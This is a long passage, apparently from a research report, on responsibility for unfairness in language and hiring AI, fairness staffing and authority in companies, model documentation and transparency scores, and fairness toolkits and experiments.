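As an example of a vague requirement, Boufaied and colleagues cite a rule that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". The rule doesn't tell a developer what to measure, so neither she nor her manager can check whether she has followed it. It might even forbid the use of income and credit scores, which the same paper considers legitimate grounds for a lending decision. A manager could, however, give a particular person a much narrower duty, such as "report the shortlisting rate for each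 group before every release".

### Located accountability

Many companies respond to these problems with checklists that ask engineers to think of every way their product might cause harm. Widder and Nafus argue that such lists assume a view of the whole system that nobody has. They prefer "located accountability", an idea the anthropologist Lucy Suchman wrote about in 2002. In the passage they quote, she proposed that developers see their work as "entry into the networks of working relations" rather than as making separate devices.

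People are responsible for what they can see and influence from their own position, including their dealings with those before and after them in the chain. They don't have to foresee everything, but they do have to find out how their work fits with the work of those people and pass on what they know.

One example is the parser that leaves the "degree" field blank when it doesn't recognise a foreign university. The engineer who wrote it can't know the employer's shortlisting rates. On a modular view, she has done her job if the output is in the right format. Under located accountability, she would also need to ask what the ranker does with a blank field, and warn its vendor that a blank doesn't mean "no degree". She is well placed to do this because she knows why the field is blank.

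Widder and Nafus describe three ways to put the idea into practice. The most modest keeps the modules but states who must answer which question, and lets each company add what it knows to documents that accompany the model. This is easy to introduce because it doesn't challenge how engineers work. But it leaves harms that don't fit into any module to regulators, journalists and academics.

A more ambitious approach would strengthen the links between companies by having customers routinely ask suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether annotators received a fair wage. Contracts would back up these questions. However, suppliers might not answer candidly. Widder and Nafus cite research in which AI entrepreneurs had to hide their ethics work from investors, who didn't want them to admit limitations.

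The most radical approach is to abandon modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. A team led by Mary Gray did this with community healthcare workers in North Carolina who were trying to make vaccine access fairer for Black and Latino communities. The team met weekly for 19 months, and less often for another six, to create a patient intake form.

For hiring software, stronger links between companies seem the most useful of these. A vendor with thousands of customers can't spend two years working with each, and better documents alone won't prompt anyone to ask what a blank field means. But the approach depends on customers having enough bargaining power to get answers, and small employers often lack it.

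If located accountability makes people answer only for what they can see, a company can reduce their duties by showing them less. Located accountability therefore works only if it includes a duty to ask questions and employers let engineers talk to customers and suppliers.

### What a panel of experts thinks

People who study AI risks give technology companies much more responsibility than the survey respondents apparently did. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study covered 24 risks, and participants rated responsibility only for those they knew about. One hundred claimed expertise in unfair discrimination, and 89 in systems that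 work better for some groups than others.

The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same for most. Members of the public affected by AI typically received 2 or 3. One expert argued that the public lacks the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible would misplace accountability.

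These results are general, and the experts agreed about developers especially on risks involving malicious use and the safety of AI systems. Their written comments on discrimination were more divided. One expert thought that users should bear more responsibility than the developers of general-purpose models. The expert compared such models to knives, arguing that manufacturers would make blunt knives if society blamed them more than the people who commit knife crimes. The expert also said that nobody can trace a particular case of discrimination to a particular choice of training data.

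The knife comparison doesn't suit hiring very well. A person with a knife can see what it does, but an employer can't easily see that a rented model gives lower ratings to applicants who write in a certain dialect. The point about tracing is often true of a single rejection, but less so of a pattern. For example, Steed and colleagues showed that most of the gap in their occupation classifier came from the biographies used for fine-tuning.

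Another expert pointed to cloud platforms, because a small developer may switch on the platform's bias detection tool and trust it. The platform's choices about which tools to offer, and at what price, therefore affect how much bias developers find. This expert also expected users to learn about bias and check the results. Someone else pointed out that some governments use AI to discriminate deliberately, and gave the treatment of Uyghurs as an example. Relying on governments alone to prevent discrimination is therefore a problem.

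The panel and the survey respondents agree that governments should do a great deal. They may differ less over companies than they appear to, because the panel could give several actors the top rating, while the survey respondents had to rank one group above another. The panel also rated engineers' employers but not the engineers themselves, and it rated deployers separately, giving them moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

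The experts' jobs, like the practitioners', may have influenced their answers. Of the 227 experts whose type of organisation the study records, nine worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments. Most of the panel, like most of the engineers, probably assigned the main responsibility to organisations they didn't work for.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, but asked for a single rating. As they acknowledge, this rating doesn't distinguish between who should act, who could act and whose action would make the difference. A high score for developers might mean that they are at fault, or only that they have the best engineers.

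Developers and governments, the two main candidates, may also fail together, according to the study. Competition gives developers a reason to spend less on precautions and to press governments for weaker rules.

### Evasion or limited power?

Whether engineers are evading responsibility depends on what they could have done. Common reasons for passing responsibility to others are often partly true. The right-hand column below gives examples of what someone giving each reason could usually still do.

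| Reason given | What is true about it | What the speaker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The data was already collected | They can't change who is in it | Count which groups are missing and tell the team |
| We didn't write the framework | They may be unable to correct it | Test it first, or choose another |
| The client has the final responsibility | The client decides how to use the product | Tell the client what nobody has tested |
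| We can't follow 10,000 clients | They can't check each one | Remove features that make misuse easy |

Some engineers had little say. One participant in Widder and Nafus's study learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it. Knowledge can be limited too. Reed and colleagues note that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk.

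But other participants found that they could do something. One team removed parts of its software that made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person. This made misuse harder but did not prevent it, because anyone determined could still train their own model.

In another case, a client wanted a team to build a system to track the movements of garment workers. An engineer watched videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. But the team never told the client about the objection, so the client could take the same project to another supplier.

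These examples suggest that engineers sometimes underestimate their power. Widder and Nafus also noticed that participants often described their own choices as though nobody had made them. The translation engineer, for instance, said that his data "was taken from official available sources". To the researchers, he and others like him seemed to be stating what they regarded as facts rather than making excuses. Interviews record what people think they can do, so they can't settle whether such beliefs are accurate. A better test would be to see whether some engineers manage to do what others in similar jobs call impossible.

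An engineer's limited power doesn't excuse her employer. The company decides how to divide the work, whether engineers meet customers and which contracts to accept. If nobody at a vendor knows both how the parser treats foreign degrees and how customers use its output, the way the vendor divides the work is partly to blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes this as the problem of many hands within a single organisation.

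Companies use the same reasoning about their contractors. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder writes that OpenAI denied accountability for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, because it had outsourced the work. Nike had at first said much the same about the factories that made its shoes. This is closer to evasion than the translation engineer's answer, because a company can set conditions on pay and treatment before it hires a contractor.

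Respondents who ranked governments first may also have been avoiding the issue, but some may have wanted the support that a law can give. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus's participants brought up privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company, which gave them a shared vocabulary and a procedure for raising problems. A law against discriminatory software could help in the same way, because an engineer who wants to test for disparities would no longer need to persuade her manager that the test is worth the money. Waiting for a law becomes an excuse if respondents put off tests they could already run, such as giving the parser a few hundred CVs with foreign degrees and counting the blanks.

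## Time, staff and authority for fairness work

An engineer might need two days to run a few hundred CVs with foreign degrees through a parser and count the fields it leaves blank. Her manager has to give her that time, and if the parser does badly, someone needs the authority to delay the release until she has fixed it. Researchers have asked people in industry about such conditions for years, and most of the answers are discouraging.

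### What 161 studies report

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and related concerns. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only studies based on interviews, surveys or workshops with people who work on AI in companies, or on observation of them. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025, and more than half appeared in 2023 and 2024.

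Fairness work has progressed. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness as relevant to their work until a researcher asked about it, and those who found a bias often did so by accident. Later studies describe companies with dedicated engineers, designers and policy analysts, and teams with regular procedures for fairness testing. Some teams now look for bias in the training data while they are still deciding what the system should predict. Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people, but the review also cites a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too thought AI ethics had come to matter more.

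The obstacles to fairness work have persisted. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give it a lower priority than building and releasing products, and more than 120 report that the people who do it often lack the necessary expertise. These figures show how common the complaints are in the research, but not what share of companies has these problems.

The evidence also has a more basic weakness, which is that 106 of the studies used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. It therefore tells us much more about what practitioners think stands in their way than about which changes would help. Few of the papers focus on generative AI, and many aren't about language at all. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Their main finding is unflattering to large technology companies,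 so these connections are more a reason for caution about the progress they report than about the obstacles.

### Hours and money

Early studies found people doing much of this work unofficially. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Only 21% of those surveyed said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". The interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time. They were probably more motivated than most of their colleagues, because the researchers sought out teams whose products had received bad publicity.

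For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use.

People with official fairness roles can also run short of time. Deng and colleagues report that these people often have to fit their work into a schedule and budget that the product team has set, which leaves time only for superficial tests.

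Fairness work can be expensive in ways that such a schedule doesn't allow for. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring told Holstein and colleagues that the model needed examples of African American students who had scored highly, but these were very rare in the data. Finding more meant paying people to score more essays. Suppose one in 20 of the available essays by these students would get a high mark. To find 200 high-scoring essays, the company would have to pay people to score 4,000. If the budget covered only 400, the team would find about 20, too few to test a model with any confidence.

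Fairness testing is also of little use if the team has no time to correct the problems it finds. A team that discovers it is short of time a week before the launch can only release the product anyway or miss the date. The company therefore needs to set aside enough time for both testing and corrections before it chooses a launch date.

### Specialists and the people around them

Many studies describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed. According to Deng and colleagues, companies put most of their software engineers on the main product and hire too few designers, user researchers and policy specialists for fairness work.

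A data scientist can easily compare error rates between the groups listed in the data, but may not know which comparison matters. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people usually start with attributes such as ethnicity and gender, but that comparing native speakers with everyone else may be more useful for software that assesses writing. A team with nobody who knows about language learners could easily miss that comparison.

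Specialists also have to understand each other. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies through interviews and workshops. Technical staff tended to judge a model by its outputs. Designers and product managers knew what worried customers, but often couldn't turn this into a test. For instance, an engineer may see a CV screener's false negative as one more error in a table, while a recruiter would recognise that a suitable applicant won't be interviewed and that no customer will complain about it.

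Some participants found ways to bring the two sides together. A product manager turned regular team meetings into joint evaluations, where engineers and product staff discussed what the model's false positives and false negatives meant for its actual uses. A data scientist and some user researchers wrote a glossary that explained measures such as equalised odds with examples from their company's healthcare services.

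Colleagues seldom noticed how much work fairness took. One engineer at a small firm wrote an introduction to fairness in her spare time, and the firm later gave it to all new employees. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they had already got the answer at the last one. A researcher complained that engineers and data scientists walked out of meetings and left others to work out the principles. Hiring fairness specialists can make this worse if everyone else decides fairness is now the specialists' problem.

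### Colleagues who see no need for it

Most research on responsible AI (RAI) has involved people who already care about it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) focused on people who don't. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation and interviewed some of its staff. The organisation had a governance team that offered templates, training and personal coaching.

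All this had little effect on the data scientists. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings to which the governance team was invited. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template and filled in only the part that helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates afterwards to show them to clients. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said that the project had none.

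Nahar and colleagues suspect that people overlook fairness problems partly because news coverage presents unfairness mainly as a matter of race and gender. People whose projects don't directly involve either may conclude that they have nothing to check. For example, the developer of a CV parser could fail to check whether it handles foreign degrees fairly.

The researchers then tried to reach such people with stories. They used a language model to write about harms that a participant's own system might cause, and refined the stories to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one example, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it.

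In the experiment, 29 practitioners looked for possible harms in their own projects. Each did one task without stories, then a second with either these "sticky" stories or ordinary ones from a simple prompt. The table shows the averages.

| Type of story | Minutes on first task, without stories | Minutes on second task, with stories | New categories of harm found in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
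| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that its societal harms were very low. After reading the sticky stories, the participant admitted that a model could be overfitted to English and work less well on other people's code.

The experiment shows that stories can get people to think for longer and more widely, at least while a researcher is watching, though the extra minutes can also reflect confusion or more reading. After two months the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories reported changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, but participants who had changed nothing had less reason to answer. Some stories were also so dramatic that they hardly related to the system, so a team could waste scarce hours on an unlikely disaster.

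Stories also can't replace the other conditions. A data scientist who now sees a problem still needs time to work on it and a manager who will listen.

### Authority over the launch

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Interviewees said that engineers and product managers were generally happy to help. But power in these companies centred on product launches, and a product team might well ignore a recommendation that would delay a launch or take too much time.

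The ethics workers had few formal powers, so they had to rely on persuasion. Ali and colleagues call the result "decoupling", meaning that an organisation's official policy has little connection with its daily practice or its results. They also cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

Rakova and colleagues recommend giving people at several levels of an organisation the ability to veto. A fairness specialist with a veto could hold back a product until the manager had dealt with their objection, instead of having to persuade the manager to delay the release.

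A veto also has drawbacks, because the person who holds it doesn't bear the consequences of a delay and may block a release over something trivial. Delay can also hurt the group the veto is meant to protect. In speech recognition tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a worse ratio between ethnic groups' error rates than the older Wav2Vec2, but it was much more accurate for Black users. A specialist who vetoed every increase in the ratio would have kept those users on the older system.

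A company could avoid some of this by deciding in advance which results will stop a release, and by requiring any executive who overrules the specialist to give written reasons. Nobody has yet shown that this works. Rakova and colleagues based their recommendation on interviews and a workshop whose participants were already interested in the subject. Some companies have internal review boards for algorithms, but Deng and colleagues found that these are rare and often lack clear authority.

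Some practitioners who lacked the authority to require fairness work have added it to a process that was already mandatory. A data scientist in the study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues had repeatedly failed to get the company to adopt a fairness checklist. A teammate then suggested adding the questions to the privacy assessment that every product team had to complete before a launch. Product teams then answered the questions, and people from other teams began asking how they could help. But a team can fill in a form without changing its product, and the data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last without more resources from senior managers.

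### Pay, promotion and what to count

Employees have good reason to avoid work that doesn't count towards promotion. Most of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed said their organisations didn't generally reward fairness work. Volunteers told Rakova and colleagues that they struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews. Four years after Holstein and colleagues' study, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues found that most organisations still left it out of annual evaluations.

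Fairness work is difficult partly because its success is hard to see. A product manager can count the people who use a new feature, but when an engineer stops a screener from rejecting foreign graduates, her manager can't count the rejections that never happened. Ali and colleagues describe this as one of the three main barriers in companies that set their goals by metrics.

Some practitioners use scores to encourage fairness work. One product manager rated models from 1 to 10 on whether their developers had analysed fairness and could explain the results, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Colleagues in similar roles did the same but worried that the numbers left out much of what mattered. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none.

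If a manager's bonus depends on reporting no large gap between groups, the easiest way to earn it is to test fewer groups. It seems safer to reward people for finding and correcting disparities, although they may then report some trivial ones. According to Deng and colleagues, a few companies have made good documentation part of some employees' performance targets, which at least rewards people for work that previously went unrewarded.

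### Training

People with the time and authority to test a system can still test it badly. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who didn't understand the difference between common fairness measures, and others who ran every measure in a toolkit and used the results to justify their model. Some tried to remove gender bias by deleting the column for sex. This seldom works with text, because other words still reveal gender, as Baksi and colleagues found with online biographies.

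Most practitioners learn about responsible AI on the job and largely by themselves. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who had developed training for them. The practitioners searched the web and their company's internal pages, asked colleagues, and followed researchers on social media, so what they learned depended on whom they followed and which search terms they knew. One educator suspected that a newcomer wouldn't know that the company used the term "responsible AI".

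The educators generally preferred live classes in small groups, where people could argue about why a result was unfair, but their employers wanted courses that large numbers of staff could take quickly and alone. One educator had to design an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour, and another was considering a five-minute video.

Courses also tended to favour what is easy to mark. An instructor can check at once whether someone has calculated a true positive rate correctly, but not whether they chose a sensible group to calculate it for. One educator had learners remove gender bias from word embeddings, and worried they would think some linear algebra could solve the problem. The experiments by Steed and colleagues suggest this worry was justified.

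### Speaking up and wearing out

A person who raises a fairness problem may be criticising her own manager's product shortly before a deadline. Ali and colleagues found that people who raised fairness problems took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. An engineer told Deng, Yildirim and colleagues that, as a woman of colour, she often felt uncomfortable lecturing everyone on why fairness should come first.

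Training doesn't remove this risk. Some of the educators whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed struggled to teach people how to raise a concern with their manager, and one mentioned team leaders who shut everyone down. Employees need to be able to take concerns to someone who doesn't decide their pay or promotion and who is required to respond. Some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also recommend whistle-blowing programmes for when internal routes fail. How charities, journalists or other outsiders could support these programmes is still an open question.

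Fear also affects who takes part in the research. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. The people with the most to say about retaliation may be the least likely to appear in such studies.

People who persist with fairness work can burn out. Deng and colleagues report that many studies treat staff shortages as a major cause, because people take on tasks well beyond their formal roles. A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 described stress related to this work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, although the researchers don't say why.

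Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), uses the term "ethical fatigue" for the exhaustion of repeatedly raising fairness in meetings about targets and deadlines. Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when colleagues expected them to represent everyone missing from the team. One participant said, "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy." The dissertation draws on only nine interviews (one passage gives the number as eleven), so it can't show how common the problem is. But its account fits the larger studies, and it suggests that a company can't solve the problem by hiring one committed person.

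### Teams that don't last

Fairness staff who rely on persuasion need to know whom to persuade. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships this depends on and cut people off from knowledge they needed. For example, an employee might spend months getting the parser's developers to flag unrecognised degrees. If the company then moves her to another team, her successor may not know that the blank field was a problem.

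Some companies have cut fairness work. Madaio and colleagues heard of teams that had created tutorials and courses on responsible AI before their companies merged those teams into others. Some team members lost their jobs, and others felt that producing such material was no longer part of their role.

Deng and colleagues found more dedicated fairness roles in recent studies, but they cite research that describes many of the design, user-research and policy posts as fragile. They stopped collecting papers in August 2025, and research takes time to appear. Vaast's second round of interviews, for example, took place in 2023, and the results were published in 2025. The review is therefore a poor guide to how many of these roles have survived.

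### Profit and law as motives

Practitioners who want money for fairness work often tell managers that it will pay for itself by preserving customers' trust and the company's reputation and avoiding the cost of lawsuits. This argument is sometimes true, but relying on it protects some groups much better than others.

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from a speech recognition service, and speakers of one dialect bring in 3% of this, or $300,000. If poor accuracy drives away a fifth of them, the company loses $60,000 a year and may well decide against spending $200,000 on new recordings. If the same speakers brought in 30% of the revenue, the loss would be $600,000 a year and the recordings would be well worth buying, even though the service treats each speaker equally badly in both cases.

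The argument is weaker still in hiring, because a vendor's customers are employers, not the applicants its software rejects. Employers can strengthen it by asking about fairness before they buy. According to Deng and colleagues, some teams got support for making their models easier to explain after customers asked for this.

Appeals to reputation have a similar limit. People interviewed by Rakova and colleagues got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The question works best for failures outsiders can see. Anyone can post a ridiculous transcript online, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know what the software did. Deng and colleagues also cite warnings that companies that treat fairness as a matter of profit may adopt it mainly for public relations.

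Law seems to be a stronger motive, and privacy is the best example. Privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' priorities, and the reviewers connect this with existing privacy laws. A mandatory privacy assessment gave the data scientist's fairness questions a place before the launch. Companies also start hiring people and writing policies when they only expect a law. The EU has postponed its rules for hiring software, which gives companies more time to prepare but also an excuse to delay.

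However, a law can lead companies to adopt formal requirements without assigning qualified staff to meet them. A few studies in the review looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied. Companies there often required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found something similar in how American employers responded to discrimination law. They created personnel procedures that could exist without any real reform.

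Deng and colleagues therefore want regulators to encourage or require companies to develop dedicated roles, continuing training and clear ways to escalate a concern. Existing laws do this only in part. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law both require trained people with authority, but these requirements apply to the deployer's staff, not the vendor's engineers. Colorado's law also doesn't require the two days of testing an engineer might ask her manager for.

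### Start-ups and large companies

Start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to support fairness work. People at small firms told researchers that they understood why they should check their models for bias, but could do little of it because they had to keep the firm in business. A start-up with six months of money left can't easily spend two months collecting recordings.

Large companies have more staff and procedures, but their fairness workers don't necessarily have more authority. Ali and colleagues studied companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, and ethics workers there still struggled to affect launches. Someone who notices a problem in a company of 100,000 might need months to reach a person who can stop the release, while someone in a small firm may at least be able to speak to that person. One practitioner, for example, told Madaio and colleagues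 about having to explain to the founders why a model's output was racist.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop very capable models quickly, may fit neither description. Deng and colleagues call for more research inside these companies, because their pace and the high stakes of their work may create different problems. Their practices also affect start-ups, many of which build products on a larger company's model. A firm with six engineers can't hire a linguist for every dialect its customers speak, but the model's developer probably can, and one set of test recordings could then serve every firm that uses the model.

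## Documentation, testing tools and internal audits

A start-up that builds on another company's model needs to know whose language the model learned from, how the developer tested it and which groups the tests left out, but the people who know this usually work elsewhere. Researchers have designed documents, software and review procedures to pass this information on, and some also require the recipient to act on it.

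| Tool | Who fills it in or runs it | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data statement or datasheet | The people who built the dataset | Developers choosing training data |
| Model card | The model's developer | Companies that buy the model or build on it |
| Fairness toolkit | An engineer with labelled test data | The engineer's own team |
| Checklist | The product team | Whoever approves the launch |
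| Internal audit | Company staff outside the product team | Senior managers |
| Certification | An outside auditor | Buyers and regulators |
| Hazard analysis | Staff who know the process, with fairness experts | Whoever runs the process |
| Assessment by affected people | People like those the system judges | Nobody, unless the company agrees to use it |

Researchers know much more about whether people can use these tools than about whether the tools make systems fairer. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools. Most of the publications tested usability, often with a few people in a laboratory. They rarely tested whether using the tool caused the change its designers wanted. Companies may have better evidence that they haven't published, but a buyer choosing a tool can't see it.

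### A data statement for a dialect dataset

Bender and Friedman proposed the data statement in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). In a data statement, the people who build a dataset describe its speakers, its annotators and the circumstances of collection, so that developers can judge whom a system trained on it is likely to serve well. The table fills in the main fields for an invented dataset of 20 hours of African American English, which a university recorded and a company wants to use for speech recognition.

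| Field | Entry | What a developer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Recorded to study vowels; noisy recordings discarded | It can't show how a system copes with noise |
| Language variety | African American English, Detroit | Speakers from the South may sound different |
| Speaker demographics | 60 people aged 18 to 30, 44 of them women | It has no older speakers |
| Annotator demographics | Three transcribers, none of whom speaks the dialect | The transcripts may contain "corrected" grammar |
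| Speech situation | Unscripted talk between friends | People may talk differently in a job interview |
| Text characteristics | School, work and family | Technical terms will be rare |
| Recording quality | Headsets in a quiet room | Phone calls will be harder to transcribe |

The entry about transcribers is easy to overlook. Suppose a speaker says "he working late tonight" and the transcriber writes "he is working late tonight". A recogniser that gets every spoken word right is then marked as missing one of the transcript's five words, an error rate of 20%. A developer who knew that none of the transcribers spoke the dialect could ask someone who does to check a sample before using the transcripts.

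Bender and Friedman also included an appendix for the statements of any older datasets used in the new one. Without it, the information in those statements could be lost when another organisation repackaged the recordings.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Gebru and colleagues, proposes similar documentation for data of any kind, adding questions about consent, unsuitable uses and who will maintain the dataset. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell and colleagues, proposes a document in which the developer describes the trained model, its intended uses and its test results for different groups. A card for the speech recogniser might give its error rate for each dialect and warn employers not to use it to score interviews.

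These documents can be accurate and still fail to help. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that documented one dataset with a template, then adapted its version of the template for another dataset that seemed similar. The earlier version lacked sections that were highly relevant to the new dataset, and the team left them out again. For a web corpus such as C4, nobody could fill in the speakers' ages or dialects. A developer may also read that a dataset has no older speakers and use it anyway, because there is no other.

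### What leading developers disclose

The companies with the most influence over language AI disclose very little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information, giving one point for each item a company disclosed about its main model or its own practices. The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

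Five of the items concern basic properties of the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it from the description. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed none of these. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size. Writer disclosed the size and one other item, and IBM disclosed all five. So at most two of the 13 companies disclosed the mix of languages, and a company could earn that point without mentioning dialects.

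Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published tests of the models' risks at release. None disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer can't tell whether a good result reflects ability or memorised answers. All 13 published a log of changes to their models, which helps an employer that needs to repeat its tests after an update.

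The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. A clearer sign is that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The models scored included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced, so current practice may differ.

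Customers may have some influence. Stanford CRFM reports that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on how they built their models. But the group is small, and IBM's perfect score in this area greatly raises the average.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that reporting on bias in particular has declined. Meta published strong evaluations of bias and harm with its early models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned such evaluations only vaguely with its most recent release at the time. Outsiders' evaluations were much more detailed than developers' own. Outsiders can therefore partly make up for a poor model card by testing the model themselves, but they can't write a data statement for text they haven't seen.

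### What a fairness toolkit computes

Fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 are free code libraries. An engineer supplies three columns of data: the right answer for each person, the model's prediction and the person's group. The software then calculates measures such as demographic parity and equalised odds.

For the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 suitable people in one and 30 in the other, a toolkit would report a gap in shortlisting rates but none in error rates. The engineer can't use the toolkit to determine which of these results matters.

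Toolkits also offer methods for reducing a gap. One of the simplest, reweighing, gives each training example a weight:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

In the example, each group makes up half of the applicants, and 40% of all applicants are suitable. Suitable people from the first group make up 25% of all applicants, so each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8. Suitable people from the second group make up 15%, so each gets a weight of 1.33. Once the unsuitable applicants are weighted too, both groups count as having 40 suitable people and 60 unsuitable ones.

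This is a reasonable correction if past managers underrated the second group. If their judgements were right, the model learns something false about the applicants from the weights. The calculation is the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out how the managers made their decisions.

### How practitioners use toolkits

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners while they planned a model for a hospital or an insurer. Twenty, who had already used Fairlearn or AIF360, did one task. The other ten, who had no practical experience with fairness, did a task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task with it.

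Before the tutorial, these ten didn't readily think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed whether their model's outputs might be unfair, compared measures and thought of ways to reduce a gap. But six of them used the toolkit uncritically, as did four of nine people with some experience and two of the 11 most experienced. They ran every available measure without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once it passed a threshold they had often picked arbitrarily.

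The toolkits had no visible effect on whether people considered questions of harm beyond unequal outputs, such as whether the hospital should make these predictions at all.

The study can't show that the toolkits caused the improvement, because no group did both tasks without a toolkit. The interview may also have helped. One participant said the discussion had changed their view more than the software had. Conversation seems to have mattered outside the study too. Seven participants had contact with fairness researchers and three with teams from several disciplines, and all of them chose measures to suit the use, though people who seek out such contacts may have been more thoughtful to begin with.

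Practitioners sometimes change the problem to fit a fairness toolkit. Balayn and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Singh and colleagues, 2022), one of those studies, used an anonymous survey and sessions in which practitioners thought aloud as they worked. A developer might turn a score from 1 to 10 into pass or fail because the toolkit compares pass rates. If 7 and 9 both count as a pass, but recruiters call the people with the highest scores first, the test will miss the disadvantage to a group that usually gets 7 instead of 9.

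### An experiment that measured bias

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the kind of test that most tools never undergo. About 400 engineers, most of them on a university programming course, each built an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from biographical details. The researchers knew the real scores of the 20,000 people in the test, so they could measure bias directly.

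The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups. The first group got training data from a distorted sample of people, and the second got data without this distortion. The third got the distorted data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the distorted data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the sample.

Better data reduced bias, and about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. The guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it. Most engineers given the guide didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers given only the reminder.

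This suggests that companies need to do more than send engineers a guide. But understanding the guide may not have caused the improvement, because the researchers couldn't assign understanding at random and more capable engineers may have done better anyway. The task also didn't involve language, though the result about data fits the experiments with online biographies, where most of the gender gap came from the fine-tuning data.

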